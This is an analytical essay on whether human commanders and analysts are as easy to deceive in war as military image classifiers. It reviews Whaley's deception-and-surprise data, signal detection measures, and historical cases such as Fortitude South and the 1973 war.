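# Are human operators as easy to deceive in war as machine classifiers?

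## What does it mean to ask who is easier to deceive?

Military deception is the practice of making an enemy believe something false to benefit from what the enemy then does. For most of history, it had to fool a person, such as a sentry, a scout or a general reading reports. Armed forces now also use image classifiers, which are programs (usually neural networks) that assign a label such as "tank" or "truck" to a picture or other sensor reading. These programs make their own kinds of mistakes. A decoy (a false object or signal made to pass for a real target), odd paint, or a specially computed pattern that a person would barely notice can trigger the wrong label.

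Critics of autonomous weapons, which once activated select and attack targets without further human action, count this weakness as a reason to keep people in control. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, call human control a "fail-safe" against it. The usual reply is the "humans also err" argument, which in its shortest form has three steps:

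1. An enemy can fool a classifier.
2. An enemy can fool a soldier, an analyst or a commander too.
3. So the fact that an enemy can fool classifiers is no special reason to keep people in control of weapons.

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Heller (2025) argues that complaints about poor data and inadequate testing "apply equally to humans", and adds that people are not very good at recognising objects either. Heller (2023) had earlier accused critics of autonomous weapons of comparing machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons well.

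Nobody in the dispute doubts the first step. The second, that people can also be deceived, is true but too weak to support the third, because two safeguards can both fail sometimes and still differ greatly in reliability. The conclusion requires that deception work on people roughly as often as on classifiers under comparable conditions, and that a person checking a classifier's output add little protection. The second step needs testing in that stronger form, and then so does the inference to the conclusion.

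### Who does the looking

"Human operator" can refer to at least three roles. A soldier or pilot looks through a sight or a windscreen and may have only seconds to decide. An imagery analyst works from drone video and satellite pictures and can often compare data from different sensors. A commander seldom sees the target and decides from what others report.

In a study for the CIA, *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) trace how a false signal reaches its target. Monitors pick it up, analysts evaluate it, and gatekeepers decide what to pass on to the leaders whose decision the deceiver wants to change. The signal may arrive garbled, analysts may misread or discard it, or nobody may notice it. Fooling "the human" can therefore mean fooling one observer or a whole staff, and there is no reason to expect the same success rate for both.

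A classifier usually works near the start of that route. One current example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for targeting. Its computer-vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and mark each with a yellow box, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. A user can then pick a target, compare the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike. The United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

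The human role in targeting can shrink considerably before it disappears. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that Palantir, which makes Maven's software, can automate parts of the process so that an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. An autonomous weapon removes the approval step too.

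### Detecting, identifying, judging intention

A deception can make an observer fail at any of three tasks: detecting an object, identifying it, or judging what the enemy intends to do.

A battalion of tanks under nets in a wood may escape detection. Inflatable copies in the next field are meant to be detected and misidentified as real tanks. If the real tanks drive about in full view, far from where the attack will come, an observer can detect and identify every one of them and still draw the wrong conclusion about where to expect it.

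Classifiers mostly do the first two tasks. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs Maven's computer-vision work, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes that work as detecting, identifying and characterising objects, and telling objects from non-objects. The division is no longer absolute, since CSIS relays a former Maven official's account of language models helping analysts interpret an adversary's intent. But the analyst or commander still has to decide what the enemy is up to.

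The best-known deceptions in military history targeted that third task. Before invading the Soviet Union in June 1941 (Operation Barbarossa), Germany could not hide its build-up along the border, so it passed the build-up off as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain. Stalin could not have uncovered this deception just by identifying the tanks correctly. Fortitude South, the Allied deception around the Normandy landings of 1944, did use fakes, including simulated troop concentrations in south-east England. But the fakes were there to support a story about Allied intentions, that Normandy was only the preliminary to a bigger landing at the Pas de Calais.

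This matters for the "humans also err" argument because the argument can compare failures at different tasks. Stalin misjudged an enemy's plans, while a classifier cited by Amoroso and colleagues labeled a turtle a rifle. Even if leaders are bad at guessing an enemy's plans, a pilot won't necessarily bomb an inflatable tank, and a classifier that never misidentified a turtle still could not predict where an enemy would land.

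### Hiding, showing, and what the victim ends up believing

Deceivers can hide the truth or show the victim something false. The clearest example of hiding is camouflage, the colour, pattern or covering that makes a real target hard to detect or identify. Showing need not be visual. *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) describes how drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines before an attack near Lyptsi, in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. The loudspeakers played recorded Ukrainian voices so that soldiers seemed to be present where there were none. Most large deceptions combine hiding and showing. Daniel and colleagues argue that secrecy is at the core of every deception, because the deceiver has some truth to protect even in the most elaborate show.

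Their better-known distinction concerns the victim's state of mind. An ambiguity-increasing deception ("A-type") leaves the victim unsure what to believe. The victim may then wait for more information, or spread forces thinly to cover every possibility, and the deceiver gains from either. Plan Bodyguard, the overall Allied deception plan for 1944, contained many deceptions of this sort. It threatened landings in Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, which helped hold German forces in Norway and the Balkans when Germany needed them more in France. The lies must be plausible, and the threat serious enough that the victim cannot ignore it.

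A misleading deception ("M-type") instead reduces ambiguity by building up one wrong alternative until the victim commits fully to it. The strongest example given is Barbarossa, where Stalin expected an ultimatum before any attack and the Germans encouraged that expectation. The distinction survives in US Army doctrine, which, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), refers to making an enemy decision maker "especially certain and very wrong".

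Real cases fall between the two. Daniel and colleagues place Fortitude South about three-quarters of the way towards pure misdirection, since Hitler and most of his generals were fairly sure the landing would come at Calais but still covered the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. They also note that a plan meant to mislead tends to turn into one that merely confuses, because prudent commanders keep something back for the other possibilities.

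Misleading deception has an obvious counterpart in a machine classifier, which can assign a wrong label with a high confidence score. Deception through ambiguity is harder to apply to a classifier. It works on a commander because the commander hesitates or hedges, but a classifier with a fixed threshold does neither. It places a doubtful reading on one side of the threshold or the other, unless its designers have given it a way to hand doubtful cases to a person.

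### Counting who gets fooled

Measuring how often people or classifiers are fooled requires first defining what counts as being fooled. Daniel and colleagues give a deceiver three successive goals: to shape what the target believes, to influence what the target does, and to benefit from that action. They complain that people often call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first. By their standard, a decoy that a classifier labels "tank" but an analyst then rejects has not worked, even though it fooled the classifier.

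Even if we measure only whether an observer attacks, a single figure for "percent fooled" is not enough. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for studying how people tell two kinds of thing apart, explains why. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the theory as follows. Each object gives the observer some amount of evidence, such as how tank-like it seems. Real tanks give more evidence on average than decoys do, but the two ranges overlap. The observer answers "tank" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off they have chosen, called the criterion. The hit rate is the share of real targets that the observer calls real, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false targets that the observer calls real.

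Both rates depend on two things at once. One is sensitivity, how far apart tanks and decoys lie in the evidence available to the observer. The other is caution, where the observer has put the criterion. Lower the criterion and both rates go up; raise it and both go down. To get at sensitivity alone, the theory uses a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

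The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. A d′ of 0 means the observer cannot tell tanks from decoys, and a larger d′ means the observer tells them apart better.

Suppose two observers, one bold and one cautious, are each shown 100 tanks and 100 decoys. Either observer could be a person or a program.

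| | Bold observer | Cautious observer |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks attacked (of 100) | 90 | 60 |
| Decoys attacked (of 100) | 60 | 20 |
| z(hit rate) | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | 0.25 | −0.84 |
| d′ | 1.03 | 1.09 |

Judged by the number of decoys attacked, the bold observer looks three times as easy to fool. But an enemy who relies on camouflage cares about missed tanks, and the cautious observer misses four times as many, 40 against 10. Their d′ values are nearly the same, so the two differ almost entirely in their willingness to shoot. Shown one tank and one decoy side by side, the bold observer would pick out the tank about 77 percent of the time and the cautious observer about 78 percent. If the bold observer became cautious enough to attack only 20 decoys, the model predicts about 57 hits on real tanks, close to the cautious observer's 60.

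That willingness can change without any change in eyesight or software. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that the criterion moves with the payoffs for hits and false alarms. A pilot under fire may therefore produce very different figures from the same pilot on a quiet patrol. With a classifier, an engineer can often move the threshold directly. So a trial that reports only how many decoys each side attacked may have measured the pilots' orders and the engineers' settings.

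Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ is independent of caution only if the evidence from targets and the evidence from false targets both follow a bell curve, with the same spread. Testing this requires the observer to give graded ratings rather than yes-or-no answers. A mix of excellent and poor decoys could easily break the equal-spread assumption. d′ also describes an observer facing a particular set of decoys at a particular range, so a value for pilots looking at plywood tanks cannot be compared with a value for a classifier looking at computed patterns.

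The measure is also little use for judging intentions, because nobody can observe 100 trials. Theodore Sarbin, a psychologist who contributed to the 1980 volume, held that each strategic deception is in effect a unique event, which statistics from many similar cases cannot predict. Most of the evidence about commanders therefore has to come from case histories.

### Mistakes that nobody arranged

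A tired pilot might mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle at dusk, and a classifier trained on summer pictures might mislabel a truck in snow. Either error could kill someone, but neither is deception, because no enemy caused it. It is easy to confuse ordinary error with deception in this debate because people use the same words ("fooled", "mistook") for both.

An error rate depends heavily on whether an enemy is trying to cause mistakes. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 percent of vehicles in ordinary pictures. If an enemy finds a paint scheme that defeats it nine times in ten, and paints every vehicle that way, the error rate rises to 90 percent. The 5 percent was an average over conditions that nobody chose in order to cause mistakes. People's error rates could rise in the same way if some trick works on most of them. Among Maven's achievements, NGA lists accuracy that can "meet or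 exceed" human detection and classification. That may well be right, but it does not settle which is easier to deceive, because the agency does not say whether anyone was trying to fool the system or the people it was compared with. The misidentification statistics from Iraq and Afghanistan that Heller cites against human soldiers have a similar limit. Unless they separate the mistakes an enemy induced from the rest, they show that soldiers misidentify things, but not how easily an enemy can make them do so.

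The two kinds of error are also hard to separate in historical cases. Daniel and colleagues point out that the most common deceptions are also the hardest to evaluate, because they build on a false belief the victim already holds or on confusion that already exists. In 1973 Arab forces planted signals of calm before attacking Israel, whose analysts had already judged an attack unlikely. Daniel and colleagues say one cannot know for sure whether the Israelis would have been just as complacent without the signals, so a surprise attack with a deception plan behind it is not automatically a case of people being deceived.

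## How often has deception surprised human commanders?

In *Stratagem*, Whaley (1969) gathered 168 battles from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968 and noted for each whether the attacker used deception and whether the attack came as a surprise. He later enlarged the set, and a CIA paper from April 1980, *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, calculated that attacks using deception surprised the victim 93 percent of the time.

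This figure is probably too high, and it is not quite the right measure for the "humans also err" argument. Taken at face value, it would strongly support that argument, because only a very poor classifier could do worse.

### What Whaley counted

Whaley, then at MIT's Center for International Studies, was testing Roberta Wohlstetter's explanation of surprise attacks, which she had drawn from Pearl Harbor. She argued that the warnings exist, but are mixed with so many irrelevant signals that people can pick them out only in hindsight. Whaley wanted to know how often that explanation held, and how often the attacker had deliberately planted false signals.

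He therefore needed to define deception and surprise separately. Surprise meant a sudden military action that the victim had not predicted. Deception meant an act intended to mislead the victim, so a victim who misread the situation unaided did not count. Under these definitions, either could occur without the other.

For strategic operations, those big enough to affect a country's mobilisation or overall war plan, he tried to include every case of deception or surprise he could find. For smaller, "tactical" battles he picked 47 examples. He picked another 53 battles because the sources indicated that they had involved neither deception nor surprise. The cases with at least one of the two divide as follows (he found one further strategic case too late to include):

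| | Strategic | Tactical |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and surprise | 49 | 25 |
| Surprise without deception | 11 | 19 |
| Deception without surprise | 7 | 3 |

Surprise thus accompanied 74 of 84 deceptions, or 88 percent.

Even the tactical battles were large, and in only two of the 168 did the attacker begin with less than a division, or about 5,000 men. The victim in this data is therefore nearly always a headquarters with an intelligence service that misjudged the enemy's plan. A gunner's mistaking a plywood tank for a real one is included only if it was part of a much larger deception.

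### From 88 percent to 93

By 1979 Whaley had a database of 232 battles in 20 wars, running up to 1973. The main table in the CIA paper covers 224 of them:

| | Surprise | No surprise | Total | Share with surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With deception | 129 | 9 | 138 | 93% |
| Without deception | 27 | 59 | 86 | 31% |

Another table in the paper gives 123 of 131, or 94 percent, which does not change the conclusion. It leaves out seven deceptions, six of which achieved surprise, most likely because information about them was missing. A table that splits the cases by another question, such as whether the deception played on what the victim already expected, has to omit any battle for which the answer is unknown.

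Since the 1969 study, the number of recorded deceptions had risen from 84 to 138, but deceptions without surprise had fallen from 10 to 9. Surprises without deception had fallen from 30 to 27, although the set had grown by 64 battles. Some of the old cases must therefore have changed category or been dropped. These changes may be justified, because Britain and the United States began opening their files on wartime deception soon after the first study. Still, each entry depends on a historian's judgement, and most depend on the same historian's.

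For example, Wohlstetter treated Pearl Harbor as the classic case of warnings lost in noise, while Whaley attributed the surprise mainly to a well-designed Japanese deception.

The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 is an even harder case. Whaley counts it as a deception that achieved surprise, with military exercises as the cover. It certainly surprised almost all of the Czechoslovak party leadership. Western intelligence services were only partly surprised, and in May a West German government spokesman had told a press conference that the manoeuvres were cover for an invasion plan, though his government denied it and reprimanded him. Whether there was any deception at all depends on when the Soviet leaders decided to invade. If they decided only in the last days, they had been negotiating in good faith and then improvised. Whaley favoured an earlier date for the decision,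 but he acknowledged that the experts disagreed.

### The failures that left no record

In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley says he adopted a rule of thumb about halfway through the research. Whenever a source reported surprise, he looked closely for even faint hints of deception. Only six of his cases came already labelled as deceptions, so he had to identify the rest himself.

This method is sensible but biased. He searched for ruses when an army had been surprised but not when it was ready, so a ruse that the army had ignored was much less likely to enter the data. He also used lopsided casualties as a clue. This makes one of his best-known results partly circular, because it says that victims of surprise attacks suffered about five casualties for each of the attacker's, compared with roughly one for one without surprise.

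The people who wrote his sources also had reasons to leave out failed deceptions. His checklist asked whether the victim admitted to surprise and whether the other side admitted to deception. A beaten general has good reason to plead surprise, but a planner whose dummy camp drew no response has little reason to mention it in his memoirs, and may never find out whether the enemy noticed it.

The data includes some failures. At Midway in June 1942, poor Japanese security let the Americans see past a rather crude deception and set an ambush. But the data has no separate entry for Cockade, a well-documented failure. This was a set of British deceptions in 1943 meant to persuade Germany that an invasion of western Europe was coming that year. Its centrepiece, Operation Starkey, sent a mock invasion force towards the French coast to draw the German air force into battle, but the Germans hardly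 reacted. Whaley mentions Cockade only in passing, as a success, crediting it with tying down perhaps 30 of the nearly 50 German divisions in France and the Low Countries. The divisions were there, but that doesn't show that Cockade kept them there.

Nobody knows how many failures are missing. It is easy to work out how much they would matter, though, since each one adds to the total number of deceptions and nothing to the number of surprises:

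| Unrecorded failures | Surprises out of all deceptions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129 of 138 | 93% |
| 20 | 129 of 158 | 82% |
| 60 | 129 of 198 | 65% |
| 120 | 129 of 258 | 50% |
| 273 | 129 of 411 | 31% |

Sixty missing failures would lower the rate from 93 to 65 percent. That is about one missing failure for every two recorded successes, which does not seem far-fetched. Lowering the rate to the 31 percent for attacks without deception would take about 273 missing failures, twice the number of recorded deceptions of every kind. Missing failures could therefore make the 93 percent much too high, but they probably don't account for the whole gap between the two rates.

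Other omissions bias the figures in the opposite direction. Whaley says that battles with neither deception nor surprise are grossly under-represented in his 1969 set, as one would expect, since ordinary frontal attacks are common and uninteresting. If the later set is missing 100 such battles, including them would lower the rate of surprise without deception from 31 percent (27 of 86) to 15 percent (27 of 186). Some deceptions may also have worked so well, or stayed secret for so long, that the battle was recorded as a surprise without deception.

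None of this is ordinary sampling error, which a larger sample would reduce. The CIA analysts acknowledge that their tactical cases are a convenience sample, made up of battles for which they had material. In 1969, Whaley refused to use statistical tests because his selected cases were not a random sample, and he warned readers against applying his percentages to other battles.

### Surprise is not the same as belief

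A commander can be surprised without having believed the enemy's story. Whaley counts it as surprise if the victim is wrong about any one of five things: whether an attack is coming at all, and its place, time, strength and style (the weapons and tactics). Of the 108 surprises he broke down in this way, 78 involved the place of the attack but only 36 involved whether it would come at all, and just five involved every category. He was never comfortable with the measure, and wrote in 2007 that surprise is probably never total or wholly absent.

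Counting any one of several mistakes as surprise raises the rate. Suppose a commander believes no false story but has only an even chance of being right about each of the attack's place, time and strength. If the three guesses are independent, he gets them all right one time in eight, so the attack surprises him 88 percent of the time. The true figure would be lower because real guesses are not independent. In Whaley's data, surprise about place usually came together with surprise about time or strength. But uncertainty alone could still account for a good part of a high surprise rate.

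Van Vleet (1985), in *Tactical Military Deception*, describes a duel in which blue and red can see each other and whoever lands the first killing shot wins. Blue sets up a dummy of itself. If the dummy looks more real than blue does, red shoots at it and loses. If the two look identical, red has only a 50 percent chance of picking the right one, even if it knows that one is a fake.

Whaley's figures on feints are consistent with this. Victims avoided surprise about the location in 23 of 49 battles where the attacker threatened only one place, 8 of 30 where he threatened two, and none of the 7 where he threatened five or more. A victim who must cover many places will often be wrong about the real one, whether or not he believes the attack will come at any of the others.

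A deception can also be believed without causing surprise. Two of the ten apparent failures in the 1969 table concern Germany's planned invasion of Britain in 1940. Whaley notes that the deception succeeded in both cases, but no invasion followed, so there could be no surprise. Hitler kept up the pretence after he had dropped the plan, and Whaley estimates that this held some 25 British divisions at home for about 18 months.

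The book's closest thing to a direct test of belief is a group of ten cases of surprise or deception in which the victim obtained detailed documents about the attacker's plans. The victims believed all five sets of documents that were planted and dismissed four of the five genuine sets, which the attacker had lost by accident. They judged only one of the ten correctly, while tossing a coin would have averaged five.

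That result is startling, but it rests on ten documents, and the way the cases were chosen makes it look worse than it is. The list includes only battles that involved surprise or deception, so it tends to leave out cases where an army captured a genuine plan, believed it and met the attack fully prepared.

### Did the deception do the work?

Deception and surprise may also occur together because the same staffs are good at both. A capable headquarters that prepares a deception will probably guard its plans, move its troops by night and attack sooner than the enemy thinks possible. Whaley concedes that his kind of analysis cannot prove causation, and that generals who think deceptively might share the kind of personality that wins.

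Whaley's tables show how easily a high rate can mislead. In the 1969 set, 49 of the 58 attacks that began between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. (84 percent) achieved surprise. Darkness plausibly helps, but 12 of the 14 attacks that began on a Friday (86 percent) also achieved surprise, and Whaley had no explanation for that. Rates this high are easy to find in a set where 62 percent of all attacks achieved surprise, and that share is so high because he sought out cases of surprise.

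The link between deception and surprise passes some checks that the Friday effect would probably fail. For example, it holds in land battles alone, where surprise occurred in 92 percent of the battles with deception (46 of 50) and 35 percent of those without it (26 of 75). Amphibious landings therefore don't explain the whole effect. They could have contributed to it because an attacker coming from the sea can choose among many beaches, and attackers used deception in 85 percent of the landings in the set but only 40 percent of the land battles.

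More deception also went with more surprise. Whaley counted how many kinds of ruse each attacker used, such as feints, dummy installations, false radio traffic and planted rumours. Where he found none, the victim was wrong in at least four of the five respects in only 4 percent of battles. That share rose to 12 percent with one to four kinds of ruse, and to 56 percent (9 of 16 battles) with five or more. We would expect this pattern if deception causes surprise, but uneven documentation could produce roughly the same one, because a historian can find more ruses and more mistakes in a well-documented battle.

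Deception probably makes surprise considerably more likely, but how much of the gap between 93 and 31 percent it accounts for is unknown.

### Later work on the same battles

An independent count would help a great deal, but as of 2007 Whaley knew of none. He wrote that his book had led to three substantial analyses but no real attempt to replicate or extend it. William Harris of the RAND Corporation wrote a detailed critique in 1973, which Whaley admired as a contribution to theory. Ronald Sherwin analysed 93 strategic deceptions in 1982, using data Whaley supplied. Van Vleet, a US Army major, used the same database to work out how an army division should plan deceptions. Because Sherwin and Van Vleet both relied on Whaley's coding, their studies cannot show whether another historian would have coded the battles the same way.

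The data also end in 1973, before drones and satellite surveillance became widespread. Whaley argued in 1969 that better surveillance was making surprise rarer except where attackers used deception, and in 2007 he asked others to add the Iran-Iraq War, the 1991 Gulf War and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Without those wars, the rates come from commanders who knew much less about what was in front of them than commanders do now.

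### Commanders and classifiers on one scale

The record is flawed, but it rules out the idealised commander whom Heller accuses critics of autonomous weapons of imagining. Whaley found that the victims had at least some warning in every case of surprise. He also concluded that deceivers almost always succeed, however skilled their victims are at deception themselves. His example was the British, who ran the most elaborate deceptions of the Second World War, including the one for Normandy, and still fell for Hitler's much flimsier invasion hoax. Both findings come from a set of cases that favours successful deceptions, but a very large number of failed ones would have to be missing for commanders to look hard to fool.

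That evidence supports the second step of the "humans also err" argument only for headquarters judging what an enemy intends to do. We can infer very little from it about an analyst with the narrower job of deciding whether the vehicle in Maven's yellow box is real.

No matching figure exists for machines, and it is not obvious what one would measure. A classifier that labels vehicles does not predict where the enemy will attack, so it cannot be surprised in Whaley's sense. The closest equivalent would be a list of military operations in which one side tried to fool the other's classifiers, recording whether the trick changed what the other side did. Whaley's data ends decades before armies had such systems. A list compiled today would also be missing failed deceptions, as his is, because an army whose painted trucks were recognised anyway would have little reason to publicise it. An army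 whose classifiers were fooled would have even less reason to do so.

Laboratory tests can supply a percentage, based on far better records than history offers. A tester knows which pictures show real tanks, can run the same classifier on thousands of them, and can count failed attacks as well as successful ones. But the result is a share of pictures, under an attack the tester chose, while Whaley's rate is a share of operations, each of which may have involved months of planning, hundreds of reports and a staff arguing over what they meant. Comparing his 93 percent with a laboratory figure of, say, 90 percent would therefore not show that commanders and classifiers are about equally easy to deceive.

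## Why do commanders believe false pictures?

Whaley's battles give a rough idea of how often deception succeeds, but not why. The CIA analysts who reworked his data in 1980 also looked for reasons, and four are relevant here. The victim may already believe the story, may pay less attention to a warning sign after seeing it repeatedly, may doubt a new alarm because an earlier one proved false, or may have drawn a general rule from a few past cases. Some of these weaknesses depend on human motives, while others could affect any observer that learns from experience, including a machine.

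### A story the victim already believes

Magruder's principle is that it is easier to strengthen a belief the enemy already has than to replace it. It is named after John B. Magruder, a Confederate general who in 1862 marched a small force back and forth at Yorktown, Virginia, to make it look large. The Union commander, George McClellan, already thought the enemy outnumbered him, and he began a siege.

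The Allies knew from decoded German radio messages that Hitler expected the 1944 invasion at the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. Fortitude South, the Allied deception plan, therefore only had to reinforce this belief. *Second World War Deception* (Bacon, 1998) describes how the Allies invented an army group of 150,000 men in eastern England under General Patton. They also bombed the Calais area more heavily than Normandy. Before the landing, they used double agents and false radio traffic to suggest that the main attack would come at Calais in late July. Afterwards, the Allies presented the Normandy landing as a feint.

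That second story had to survive the arrival of a huge Allied army in the wrong place. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, helps explain how it could:

$$\frac{P(\text{Calais}\mid\text{landing})}{P(\text{Normandy}\mid\text{landing})}=\frac{P(\text{Calais})}{P(\text{Normandy})}\times\frac{P(\text{landing}\mid\text{Calais})}{P(\text{landing}\mid\text{Normandy})}$$

Suppose a German staff officer thinks the main attack is four times as likely to come at Calais as in Normandy, and then hears that troops have landed in Normandy. If he considers that landing 20 times as likely if the main attack is in Normandy as if it is at Calais, his odds shift from 4 to 1 for Calais to 5 to 1 for Normandy. But if he believes an army group is waiting in eastern England, he will expect a diversion first. He might then consider the landing only twice as likely if the main attack is in Normandy,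 which leaves his odds at 2 to 1 for Calais.

The numbers are invented, but the officer reasons correctly in both cases. The imaginary army group misleads him by changing what he infers from the landing. Adolf Galland, who commanded Germany's fighter force, recalled that the high command delayed sending fighters to France because it thought for a time that the Normandy landing was a feint.

A year earlier, Hitler's fear of a landing in the Balkans helped the Allies hide their plan to invade Sicily. For Operation Barclay, they invented 12 divisions in the eastern Mediterranean, and Germany raised its force in the Balkans from 8 divisions to 18. Bacon adds that the German high command thought the Allies had twice as many divisions in the region as they did, and continued to believe this until the end of the war.

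Cockade, the failed deception of 1943, contradicted what German leaders expected. They did not think the Allies would invade western Europe that year, and they moved ten divisions out of northern France. The plan had other problems too. Its cover story had American troops landing at Brest, beyond the range of Allied air support, and the Royal Navy refused to risk battleships as bait. Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, still believed an invasion was coming. His superiors rejected the story but accepted some of the evidence for it. The Germans counted 51 Allied divisions in the British Isles when there were 17, an error the Allies could build on in 1944.

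The CIA paper splits 131 deceptions by whether they matched what the victim already expected:

| | Surprise | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the victim's preconceptions | 106 | 110 | 96% |
| Went against them | 17 | 21 | 81% |

The gap is in the direction Magruder's principle predicts, but it depends on eight failures, four in each row. If two of the four in the second row had been successes, the rate there would have been 90 percent. The coding may also be circular, because whoever codes the cases already knows which generals the attack surprised and may infer the generals' expectations from that.

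Even deceptions that contradicted the victim's expectations were accompanied by surprise four times in five, though both rates are probably inflated because failed deceptions are missing from the data. A wrong preconception helps the deceiver, but commanders who lacked one were often surprised too.

### Turning a warning sign into background noise

Early in 1942 three large German warships, the *Scharnhorst*, the *Gneisenau* and the *Prinz Eugen*, lay at Brest in western France. The British expected them to make a run for Germany and had radar stations along the Channel coast. The Germans jammed those stations for a few minutes each dawn, imitating atmospheric interference, and made the jamming slightly longer each day. By February, the operators had grown used to it and were reporting bad atmospheric conditions. On 12 February the ships steamed through the Strait of Dover in daylight.

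The jamming was only part of the reason. The British had also expected the ships to pass Dover at night, and the radar on some of their patrol aircraft had failed. But the jamming shows how conditioning works. An operator who compared each day's interference with the previous day's would never have seen much change, although a comparison with the month before might have alarmed him. He also had good reason not to raise the alarm at every burst of interference, because he would have been wrong every day until the ships came.

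The British used the same idea against the German rocket research station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. In August 1943 they sent small groups of Mosquitoes, fast light bombers, on routine raids to Berlin by a route that passed nearby. On the night of 17 August almost 600 heavy bombers took a similar route while a few Mosquitoes went on to Berlin as usual. The German controllers sent their night fighters to defend Berlin. Some fighter crews eventually saw the fires at Peenemünde and reached the last wave of bombers, which suffered most of the night's 40 losses. The conditioning misled the defenders only briefly, but most of the bombers needed only a short time over the target.

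### When the last alarm was false

False alerts have a similar effect on a larger scale. In the CIA paper, the attack surprised the victim in 24 of the 26 cases with earlier false alerts (92 percent), compared with 132 of the other 198 (67 percent).

Israel in 1973 is the standard example. In the spring, Egyptian military preparations led Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, to order a partial mobilisation, although the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely. The mobilisation was expensive, and Zeira proved right when no attack came. In the autumn, Egypt presented its preparations as another exercise. Zeira's analysts again judged war unlikely, partly because they believed Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike Israeli airfields. Israel ordered a general mobilisation only on the morning of 6 October, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

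After a needless mobilisation, a staff will want stronger evidence before it orders another, which signal detection theory describes as a shift in the criterion. This can be sensible, since a country that mobilises at every exercise will ruin itself. But it also helps the attacker, even if he never planned the false alert. Hitler postponed his 1940 offensive in the west many times, and each postponement made the people who had warned of it look foolish.

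The 25-point gap does not measure this effect, because deception could account for it. Surprise followed 93 percent of all the deceptions in the same data, so if most of the 26 cases also involved deception, we would expect about 92 percent even if the alerts had no effect. Measuring the effect would require comparing deceptions that followed false alerts with deceptions that did not. That comparison would be weak, because there are only 26 cases and surprise failed in only two of them.

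### A rule drawn from a few landings

Before D-Day, German staffs studied the earlier Allied landings in North Africa, Sicily and Italy and concluded that the Allies would invade only when good weather was almost certain. In early June 1944 the weather was bad, so they relaxed. Field Marshal Rommel, who commanded the defences in northern France, went home to Germany. Allied forecasters, who had better reports from the Atlantic, spotted a short break in the storms.

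The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this kind of mistake belief in the "law of small numbers". People expect a handful of cases to resemble the general pattern much more closely than they have to. Suppose the Allies had been willing to land in any weather their boats could survive, and that the weather was good two times in three. Three landings in a row would all have had good weather about 30 percent of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). Three cases would therefore be weak evidence of what the Allies would refuse to do. One of the three did not fit the rule anyway, because the fleet bound for Sicily had sailed through a gale.

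Nobody tricked the Germans into this belief, so by itself it was an ordinary error. Commanders have to generalise from few examples because important events are rare in war. But a deceiver who knows what rule they have inferred can follow it until he chooses to break it.

### How well has the psychology held up?

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people fit new information to what they already believe, and that this is often reasonable because a single intelligence report is usually ambiguous and nobody could interpret it without some theory of what the enemy is doing. A commander makes a mistake when he counts a report as support for his theory even though it would fit a rival theory just as well.

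Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, applied similar ideas to intelligence analysts. According to *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024), he thought analysts tend to choose a hypothesis because they have evidence for it, and then don't lower their confidence enough when that evidence turns out to be bad.

Psychologists call these habits confirmation bias. *CogBias* (2026) lists three forms: testing only cases where one expects a "yes", reading ambiguous evidence as support, and remembering selectively. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people often reason towards the conclusion they want.

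In the classic experiment, from 1960, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" may try 8-10-12, hear "yes", and grow more confident. The real rule was any three increasing numbers. Only six people named it at their first attempt, though 21 found it eventually. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that those six had tried 1.79 triples that contradicted their own guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for people whose first answer was wrong.

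Whitesmith, who has tested analysts' methods experimentally, lists Wason's study among several well-known ones with fewer than 50 participants, though she points out that this does not prove they lacked statistical power. Many later experiments have also found a low rate of success at the first attempt. A 2009 meta-analysis by William Hart and colleagues examined a related habit and found that, overall, people prefer to read what agrees with their opinions.

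The meaning of Wason's result is more open to dispute. Trying an example that fits your guess can also refute it, if the true rule is narrower than the guess. Suppose you guess "any increasing numbers" when the rule is "increasing even numbers". Then 1-2-3 fits your guess but gets a "no", so you learn that the guess is wrong. Wason's rule was so broad that this could hardly happen. Likewise, a commander who expects an attack at Calais has good reason to look for an army opposite Calais, because finding nothing there would count against his theory. The search fails when the enemy has guessed where he will look and put a false army there.

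There is less evidence that professional analysts generally suffer from confirmation bias. Dhami and colleagues gave 62 Dutch military analysts problems with competing hypotheses and 12 items of evidence. Most did not rely only on supporting evidence, and they considered how credible each item was. The same article reviews another trial, in which 191 law students investigating a suspect chose more questions that could clear him than questions that could incriminate him.

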